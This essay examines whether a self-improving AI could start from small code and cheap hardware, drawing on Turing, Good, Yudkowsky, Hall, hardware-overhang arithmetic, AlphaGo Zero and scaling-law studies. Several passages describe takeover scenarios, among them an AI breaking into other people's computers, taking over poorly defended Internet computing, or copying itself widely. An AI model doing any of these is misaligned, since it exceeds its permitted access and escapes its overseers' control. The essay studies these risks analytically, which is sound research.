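# From small seed programs to large trained models: could an AI still start from minimal hardware?

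## Three different senses in which an AI can be small

An AI's hardware requirements are the processors, memory and computing time needed to create and run it. These requirements matter to researchers who study AI risk because they limit who can own a powerful system, how many copies can exist at once, and whether a system outside its owners' control could keep running elsewhere. Early writers on AI takeover often pictured a seed AI, a program of modest ability that would improve its own code until it far exceeded human ability, and that was short enough to fit on almost any computer. The most capable systems of 2026 are very large sets of numbers. Running one takes racks of specialised chips, and producing one takes months of computing on much larger installations.

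The Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, had 64 kilobytes of memory. The GB300 NVL72, a current rack from the chip maker NVIDIA, holds 72 processors with 288 gigabytes each (NVIDIA, 2025). Its total of about 20.7 terabytes is some 300 million times the Commodore's memory. The code that produces a modern AI model is still short, so this ratio doesn't measure how much AI programs have grown. The set of numbers that the code produces has grown, and so has the work of producing it.

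### Models, tokens and training

Most leading AI systems are language models, which continue a text one token at a time. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, and each token has its own number. The model combines the tokens so far with many stored numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters hold what the model has learned.

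The smallest complete example is *microgpt*, a 200-line Python file that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026. It needs no additional software libraries. Its data are 32,000 first names, its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name, and its 4,192 parameters begin as random values. In each of 1,000 training steps, the program takes a name and predicts each letter from the letters before it. It then computes the loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct letter. Working backwards through the calculation, it finds whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. After about a minute on a laptop, the average loss has dropped from 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 tokens, to around 2.37,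 which corresponds to random guessing among about eleven.

Inference means using the finished weights to produce output. The program stops changing the weights, draws a letter according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. This produces invented names such as "kamon" and "vialan". Karpathy lists many differences between this toy model and the one behind ChatGPT, including trillions of tokens of training text, a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and hundreds of billions of parameters. He writes that none of these differences changes the core algorithm.

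### Arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. In an ordinary language model each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token. The backward pass in training costs about twice as much again. Training on D tokens therefore takes roughly

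C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. For *microgpt*, with 4,192 parameters and about 7,000 letters to predict, that comes to some 180 million FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need 1.2 × 10²⁶. (Some designs use only part of their weights for each token and so cost less.)

Neural networks spend the vast majority of their computation multiplying and summing large grids of numbers, according to NVIDIA. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first used to draw images in video games, do this well because they handle thousands of these calculations at once.

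Memory sets a separate limit. The N weights take up two bytes each in the common 16-bit format, or half a byte each if the operator rounds them to 4 bits. The machine also has to store intermediate results for the text so far. Training needs several times more memory because the usual method, which *microgpt* also follows, stores each weight's current gradient and two running averages of its past gradients.

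Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move numbers from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch all the weights in use. NVIDIA's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* puts its bandwidth at up to 1.8 terabytes per second. If a model's weights nearly fill the card, that bandwidth limits a single conversation to about 56 tokens a second, though the arithmetic circuits could in principle manage some 13,000. Companies that serve many customers at once recover much of this unused capacity, because one pass over the weights can advance many conversations together. Someone with one card and one task can recover far less.

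### Program length, running footprint and building cost

People who call an AI small may mean any of three quantities. Program length is the amount of code needed to write the system before it has learned anything. Running footprint is the memory, memory speed and arithmetic needed to run the trained system at a useful pace. Training computation includes both the final training run and the experiments that lead up to it. Karpathy notes that wrong settings at full scale can waste millions of dollars of computation, so teams run many smaller trials first.

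Training programs have stayed very short. *nanoGPT*, an older and faster one that Karpathy also wrote, has about 300 lines for the training loop and 300 for the model. It relies on large software libraries, but *microgpt* shows that these are needed only for speed. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a LessWrong forum essay on which computers are too weak to be dangerous, contains a guess that 64 kilobytes of machine code would be more than enough for a program that trains and runs a transformer and includes a simple physics simulation. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models. Nobody seems to have checked the 64-kilobyte figure, but the 200 lines of *microgpt* make it believable.

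Sixty-four kilobytes may be enough to store an AI's code but far too little memory to run it. The same essay's author is fairly certain that no program on a Commodore 64 could be a dangerous general intelligence, partly because a normal human vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in the machine's memory without compression.

The resources needed to run a model and to train it differ just as widely. *nanoGPT* can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In 16-bit form the weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, which any recent phone can hold, but training them takes about four days on a server with eight data-centre GPUs. A more modern model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, needs 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which a phone can still hold. By the formula above, training it takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or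 more than thirteen years of uninterrupted work for an RTX 5090 at its theoretical peak. Ordinary software shows the opposite pattern. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, yet it runs easily on phones and required no training.

Confusing these quantities leads to large errors. To decide which machines are dangerous, the LessWrong essay judges the Commodore by whether it could run a fluent system, but judges IBM's Watson, a 2011 machine with 80 teraFLOP/s (80 trillion operations per second), by whether it could have trained one. The essay estimates that Watson could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, in under a year, because Google used 123 teraFLOP/s for 57.7 days. Something is wrong with this estimate, because according to the formula for training computation, that much would cover fewer than a billion tokens, a tiny amount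 of text for so large a model. The 123 teraFLOP/s figure appears to be the speed of just one of the thousand or so chips that Google used. If so, Watson would have needed more than a century.

Of the three measures, the computation needed to train a model changes fastest over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reaching a given level of ability takes about six times less training computation each year. A model has to be trained only once, though. After that, anyone who has the weights can copy them, and each copy needs only the hardware to run it. A program copied without its weights is small enough to go anywhere, but it has to find the training text and do all the training before it can do anything of interest. If it is copied with its weights, it can start work at once, provided that the machine can hold them. At 4 bits each, a trillion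 weights take up 500 gigabytes.

### Tiers of hardware

| Tier | Example | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak FLOP/s at 4 bits | Rough price, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Recent high-end handset | 8–16 GB | Under 0.1 TB/s | Tens of trillions (8-bit whole numbers) | About $1,000 |
| Gaming PC | One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | $5,000–9,500 for the card |
| Workstation | One RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 2 × 10¹⁵ | $14,000–16,000 for the card |
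| Eight-GPU server | Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 2.3 TB | 64 TB/s | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Several hundred thousand dollars |
| Large cluster | 100,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 28,800 TB | 800,000 TB/s | 1.5 × 10²¹ | Several billion dollars |

The phone row and the prices in the bottom two rows are round estimates. Large machines have no list price because sellers quote a price for each order. NVIDIA lists a single GPU at 288 gigabytes of memory, up to 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and 15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The other server and cluster figures are these numbers multiplied by the number of GPUs.

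Chip makers count operations in different ways, so their speed figures need care. NVIDIA's specification page for the *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second). According to the database entry *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, that is the rate for 4-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips weights equal to zero. Without the shortcut the rate halves, and for the 16-bit numbers common in training it drops to 209.5 trillion. The table uses the 4-bit rate without the shortcut, which for the workstation card is half of the 4,000 TOPS that Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000*. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes the two cards as using the same chip design, so the workstation card's higher price buys three times the memory but little extra speed.

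Graphics cards for running AI at home have become more expensive. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but by the start of September 2026 it cost at least $5,000 in the US, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported third-party sellers asking as much as $9,500. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell workstation card went from $8,565 to $16,000 in NVIDIA's own US shop, though Nasir (2026), in *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*, found one elsewhere for $13,998. Prices also rose beyond the top of the range. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% rise across graphics cards in three months.

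Adding up chips also overstates what the larger machines can do, and overstates what a group of gaming cards can do even more. Inside NVIDIA's rack, each GPU exchanges data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second, under a quarter of the speed of its own memory. The network adapters for traffic beyond the rack carry 800 gigabits, or 0.1 terabytes, per second. The RTX 5090 lacks the fast link, so eight of them provide 256 gigabytes of memory in eight separate pools, which can exchange data only through the computer's ordinary expansion slots.

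At the peak rates in the table, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the gaming card about 1,900 years, the eight-GPU server 26 years and the cluster 19 hours. Actual training runs use wider number formats and fall well short of peak rates, so all three should take several times longer. The gaming card also could not hold the model in memory while training it.

The question of whether an AI could still start from minimal hardware has two parts. First, could an AI that can do skilled research and act on its own run at a useful pace on only a phone, a gaming PC or a workstation, if someone else had already paid to train it? Second, could it produce a better successor using only that hardware, and could the successor then do the same? A seed AI in the original sense would have to do both, and would also have to start from short code without trained weights. A system that rents a server, breaks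 into other people's computers or sends its hard problems to a model in a data centre may be just as dangerous, but it is no longer using minimal hardware.

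## Why early writers expected a small self-improving program

The term seed AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he defined it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive here means each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. In an early mailing-list message, he described an AI that redesigns itself repeatedly until it reaches either the limits of available hardware or the intelligence needed to create nanotechnology.

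Under these definitions a seed AI could be of any size. The case for a small one has five steps, which don't all concern the same kind of smallness:

1. Intelligence comes from a few general methods of learning and reasoning, and a system that has them can learn the rest. Programmers don't need to write its knowledge down, so program length can be small.
2. Those general methods fit into short code. This also concerns program length.
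3. AI researchers lack the right idea, not faster computers. An existing machine could therefore run the finished program, which makes the running footprint small. Thought and cheap experiments would be enough to find it, which makes the building cost small too.
4. Computers get cheaper while the search for the idea goes on. Nothing has to be small in absolute terms here, but the running footprint has to stay the same while the hardware grows.
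5. The first working program therefore has far more hardware available than it needs, and it improves by rewriting its own code. This requires a small building cost for every successor, because better versions have to come from better code and not from another long round of training.

None of the writers discussed below defended all five steps. Alan Turing came close to defending the first three. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, expected an enormous machine, and Yudkowsky denied that intelligence rests on a simple principle.

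### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought building a machine to play it well was mainly a programming problem. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favoured the low end. He believed most of this storage held visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play well, at least against a blind opponent.

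A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about half of Turing's figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He considered 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, practicable with 1950 technology. He also did not think computers needed to become faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

Turing wrote about a thousand bits of program a day. He calculated that at that rate sixty people could write the full billion bits in fifty years, if they never threw anything away. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In this scheme, only the mechanism counts towards the program's length, and the billion bits are the blank sheets that education fills in.

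The amount of teaching this estimate implies is plausible, since filling 10⁹ bits over twenty years takes about 1.6 bits per second, day and night. Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would be too slow, because the information they convey cannot exceed the number of times the teacher applies them, so he wanted the machine to take instructions in a language as well. He assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) estimates that education at less than 1% of the work of writing the adult program by hand.

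Turing's child machine differed from a seed AI because a human experimenter would improve it. Turing expected the first design to fail, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned and then try another. He compared this to evolution, except that the experimenter could trace the cause of a weakness and choose a change likely to correct it. Elsewhere in the paper, he mentions that a machine might help to write its own programs or predict the effects of changes to its own structure. He expected this in the near future but did not connect it with the child machine or with runaway growth.

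Turing was more accurate about the size of the learning program than about the storage it would need. *microgpt*, at 200 lines, is the kind of short learning program he hoped for. The smallest GPT-2, stored at 4 bits per weight, needs about 5 × 10⁸ bits, half his estimate, but it is far too weak to hold a convincing conversation. A model with a trillion weights needs 4 × 10¹² bits at the same precision, which is 4,000 times his estimate but still within the range he gave for the brain. Hall already suspected in 2007 that a billion bits was too low.

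### Good's very large machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers on seed AI took up this argument, but the machine Good had in mind was not small.

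He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. By his count, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all working at once. He thought computers would probably become a million times faster than neurons, but still considered it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working simultaneously. To connect the parts, he suggested giving many of them tiny short-range radio transmitters and receivers.

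Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He added an ordinary large computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system because he thought they would hardly affect the total. A hundred billion dollars then is roughly a trillion in today's money, and even without adjusting for inflation, it is more than ten times the price of a cluster of 100,000 current GPUs.

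Good didn't expect anyone to pay this much. He doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine existed. He jokingly called this sum a thousandth of a "keynes", a unit based on an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world.

Good allowed that a smaller machine might be enough. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may perform many more operations than a computer with reliable parts would need, so he thought it "just possible" that massive parallelism would be unnecessary. His cost estimate still assumes that the machine needs about as many parts as the brain.

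His machine also improves differently from the one in the later picture. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he proposed starting with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". If it were too selfish to design its own replacement, they could let it improve itself by growing. Good repeated the idea in 1965, writing that the machine could improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

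Good therefore argued for the intelligence explosion without assuming that the machine would run on little hardware or be cheap to build. The machine he described was a large neural network that learned from experience and handled ordinary language well, which is closer to current AI models than a short program that edits its own source code would be.

### Yudkowsky's seed was weak but not simple

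*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to build a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. The AI would begin "dumber than human" and redesign itself until it surpassed people. Yudkowsky didn't expect it to be easy to write. He thought earlier AI researchers had adopted theories that promised success with tiny resources because they worked on tiny computers. He denied that a few simple principles would be enough, even with a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. Because the work was so large, he wanted volunteers to develop the core as open-source software and an industry to grow up around it.

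Yudkowsky didn't expect the finished system to run on a home computer either. His plan included renting supercomputers for the last stage. An earlier version had spread this stage across computers on the Internet, but he dropped that idea, largely because it might provoke public protest or regulation. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. He wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with fewer resources than he had thought, and that the original plan would remain as a fallback.

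The program Yudkowsky had in mind was still not simple. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message about his design for general intelligence and seed AI, gives two initial milestones. In the first, the program's parts work separately. In the second, they work together to produce a single thought, and programmers would arrange every step of that thought in advance.

Yudkowsky's fullest argument against a simple core is in the 2002 paper. He describes human intelligence as many specialised parts that depend on one another, and compares removing one of them to removing the heart, which stops the body from working rather than just making it less efficient. He calls the search for a single principle behind intelligence "physics envy". He thinks an AI could begin in a primitive state, but that even a primitive mind might need a lot of complicated machinery. He warns that "we cannot rely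 on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", because self-improvement becomes useful only once the system has some intelligence to apply to it.

Later events went against his view of program length. The most capable current systems combine a short general learning program with a lot of hardware and data, which is close to the approach he rejected. He did accept other parts of the compact-seed argument. He thought intelligence was "more software than hardware", although he also believed the brain's raw computing power far exceeded that of any supercomputer of the time.

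He also expected a successful seed to obtain more hardware, so minimal hardware would at most be its starting point. A project with an impressive result might attract enough money to buy or rent hundreds of times as much computing power. For comparison, he cited an estimate that the prefrontal part of the brain grew sixfold relative to body size over the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. In a 2008 comment reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he mentioned a cheaper route, in which an AI takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the Internet and then defends it against other AIs.

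### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computers large enough to run many copies of an AI, or to run it much faster, as soon as its software exists. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom call this a computing overhang in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). They suppose that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time someone finds them, cheap computers are everywhere. The AIs can then copy themselves until they outnumber people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

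They give no worked figures, but a simple example shows the effect. Suppose that running one AI at human speed takes a $10 million computer, and that the price of computing halves every 18 months. The number of copies that a project can afford then depends on how long the software takes to arrive:

| Delay before the software arrives | Cost of hardware for one copy | Copies that $10 million can run |
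|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 1 |
| 5 years | About $1 million | 10 |
| 10 years | About $100,000 | 100 |
| 15 years | About $10,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 years | About $1,000 | 10,000 |

After twenty years an ordinary PC could run a copy, and a billion PCs could run a billion copies. The AI is the same in every row and needs the same computing resources to run. Only the price of those resources has fallen.

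More hardware can also make an AI think faster if it can divide its work among many processors. Hall expected computers of the same cost to become 1,000 times faster in ten years, which requires a doubling every year. At that speed, he calculated, a human-level AI could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. With a doubling every 18 months, the same speed-up takes fifteen years. Prices don't fall steadily either, as the recent rise in graphics card prices shows.

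The example also assumes that the software's arrival doesn't depend on the hardware. If researchers need a big computer to discover the program, they can't discover it long before big computers are available, and most of the delay in the table disappears.

Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Re: Blue Gene* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a short mailing-list message about a supercomputer that IBM was then planning. He thought that even a fairly modest seed AI could rework its own code for Blue Gene, and that the job would take neither human intelligence nor raw computing power. He was more worried that without such hardware the seed might never become able to rewrite its own low-level code or, worse, that its programmers might be unable to develop its basic design. In both cases, building the seed would require powerful hardware, even if the finished program would run on something much smaller.

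Modern training is an example of what he feared, because the learning itself needs a large machine. It also creates a different kind of overhang. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the finished model, so the same computation could run the model on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

The computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens could in principle let the trained model process about 60 trillion tokens. If training took 100 days, the same cluster could process about 7 million tokens a second, enough to run about 140,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Actual numbers would be lower, because writing text uses the arithmetic circuits less efficiently than training does. This capacity also belongs to whoever controls the cluster. A gaming PC's graphics card cannot hold even one copy of this model.

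### Could a program keep improving its own code?

A program with plenty of spare hardware may still be unable to use it well. Turing compared minds to piles of uranium. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one further idea, and asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

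The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, k further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

For k below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k stays at 1 or above, the total has no limit. A program with k below 1 can therefore improve itself, and even its ability to improve itself, without runaway growth. Yudkowsky similarly says that a second round of improvements need not enable a third.

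He also describes several levels of ability at which self-improvement stalls. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster by applying fixed rules, stops finding improvements once it has applied those rules everywhere it can. A program that searches through possible changes can go further, but each extra gain takes exponentially more computing. If every improvement takes ten times as much computing as the one before, a thousand times more hardware allows only three more improvements. Even an overhang as large as the one in the table's fifteen-year row would then make little difference. More advanced systems might find many small improvements on their own, yet still depend on human programmers for the ideas that make new kinds of improvement possible. Yudkowsky's argument for rapid growth applies only once the AI can produce such ideas itself.

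Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules of thumb. In 1999 Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and credited it with promising results in game-playing and circuit design. Hall recounts that Eurisko and its predecessor, AM, both appeared to work well at first and then stopped making progress. After decades of similar results, many AI researchers thought the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit was mistaken, and they called it the bootstrap fallacy.

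The economist Robin Hanson objected on different grounds in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, published in the debate volume. He asked readers to imagine a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools, until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to improve his team's own tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he thought the same was true of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because the team's output did too little to improve the people producing it.

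Hall's position lies between these views. His argument against unlimited self-improvement is that animals learn but soon reach a ceiling, and that fast learning requires built-in assumptions that make a learner less general. He gives more weight to the history of science. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans and can become rigid in their thinking, but the scientific community has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. A group of AIs that matched human scientists could therefore keep improving.

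Hall concluded that the feedback could continue without limit only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. This adds to the hardware needed, because in 2007 he thought that running even one human-level AI would take one of the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, a forecast that has held up poorly now that language models write code so well.

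He also estimated that mature, highly optimised software might run a human equivalent on 10 to 100 trillion operations per second, less than the RTX 5090's 209.5 trillion at 16 bits. But he expected early versions to need far more. His forecast of hardware progress implied that ten years later, a machine for the same price as one such supercomputer could run a thousand human-level AIs. That would be enough for a research community, but the machine would still cost millions of dollars.

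## Why ability ended up in large trained models

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that seemed to confirm much of the view that an AI could start from a small program on minimal hardware. It began with random weights and learned without human games. Within days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it needed only one machine to play.

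### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a single neural network that takes the positions of the stones and computes a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows promising moves to a position the program has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. The program then favours the move the simulations tried most often, which is usually better than the network's first guess.

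In training, the program plays against itself. After a batch of games, it adjusts the network's weights so that the network's first guesses move closer to the results of the search, and its estimates of who will win move closer to the actual outcomes. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from. This is a narrow version of the feedback that writers on seed AI hoped for, since the program changes only its weights, not its code.

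AlphaGo Zero overtook the 2016 version of AlphaGo after 36 hours of training and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72. It played on four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while the 2016 version used 48. The 2015 version used 176 GPUs. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the efficiency gains to better hardware and, more recently, better algorithms. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted experts' moves more accurately, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

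Later versions of AlphaGo needed less hardware to play but far more computation to train. The four TPUs were used only for playing. During AlphaGo Zero's training, 64 GPU workers and 19 other servers adjusted the weights while more machines generated 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one copy of the program would have needed more than twelve years to play them all, so around 1,500 copies must have been playing at once. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. An RTX 5090 running at its 16-bit peak would need about 15 years to do that much computation. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, training computation grew 300,000-fold between those two models. AlexNet, an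 image-recognition network from 2012, trained on two gaming cards in less than a week.

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he recalls that Hanson doubted that architecture, a system's basic design, mattered as much as accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. A single laboratory built it from fairly simple parts, and Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program rewriting itself.

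Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. Hanson might therefore reply that the wider world contains many facts that a machine cannot work out by thinking. Yudkowsky wanted him to state this assumption openly, because safety would then depend on it.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most practical problems still require complicated combinations of such tools, in which the mass of detail matters more than the architecture. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems with broad abilities, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

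Language models soon provided that evidence, and it did not fit either man's expectations very well.

### Scaling laws

DeepMind could replace human games with computation because a program can apply the rules of Go exactly and determine who won. There is no comparable simulator for law, chemistry or ordinary conversation. Developers of language models instead took the knowledge from text people had already written, and found that larger models absorbed more of it.

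Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The loss followed a power law, so multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor cut the loss by a fixed percentage, provided there was enough text. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 16%. Ten times more training computation, split well between model size and data, cut it by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes roughly a million times more computation.

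The shape of the network mattered much less. A model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Within the transformer family, at least, arranging the same number of parameters more cleverly seemed to help little.

Larger models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommended using most of any extra computation to make models larger. With ten times as much computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

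Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. During training, the adjustments to a model's parameters shrink on a schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to the length of each run, trained over 400 models, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks with a quarter as many parameters.

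They summarised their results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Fitting the formula to the training runs originally gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data, found that the original fit described it poorly, and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

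The table applies both fits to Chinchilla, to two ways of using ten times its training computation, and to the 8-billion-parameter model from the first section.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Loss, original fit | Loss, revised fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.89 | 1.93 |
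| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.95 | 2.02 |

Under either fit, a model ten times larger than Chinchilla, which needs ten times the memory, has a predicted loss only about 0.045 lower. In the original fit, this raises the typical probability given to the correct next token from 14.4% to 15.1%. Small differences in loss can still go with noticeable differences in ability. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.03 to 0.06 lower than Gopher's, depending on the fit, yet Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in subjects from law to physics.

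Training on ten times more text lowers the loss at least as much as using ten times more parameters, and it doesn't make the finished model harder to run. Developers can therefore train a smaller model for longer to reduce the hardware needed to run it. The model with 8 billion parameters comes close to Chinchilla's loss with about a fifth more training computation and roughly a ninth of the memory. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that hardware constraints often lead researchers to train small models for longer than is efficient.

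More text can make up for fewer parameters only to a point, because the penalty A/N^a remains even with unlimited text. To match Chinchilla, a model would need at least 3 billion parameters by the original fit, or at least 11 billion by the revised fit. These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments and apply only to the training method of 2022. At 4 bits per weight, an 11-billion-parameter model takes up less than 6 gigabytes, so the formula rules out a Chinchilla-level model in 64 kilobytes but not on a phone.

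### How much a parameter can store

Small models do worse partly because they have less room for facts. A model can add two numbers by a general method, but it can't work out a stranger's date of birth, so it has to store the date in its weights or get it from outside.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured this capacity in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024). They invented large numbers of people and gave each one a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Because they chose these facts at random, they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained, which was about 48 bits per person, apart from the name. They trained models of different sizes on texts that worded these facts in varied ways, then measured how much the models had learned. Models trained on each fact about a thousand times stored around 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range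 of sizes and shapes. With only a hundred exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorisation. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only slightly, from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

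The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 3.6-bit figure estimates raw storage, including the exact order of meaningless tokens. The 2-bit figure measures facts that a model can produce after reading them in different phrasings, which is closer to what people mean by knowledge. A model therefore needs at least about K/2 parameters to learn K bits of facts, and more if its training text rarely mentions them.

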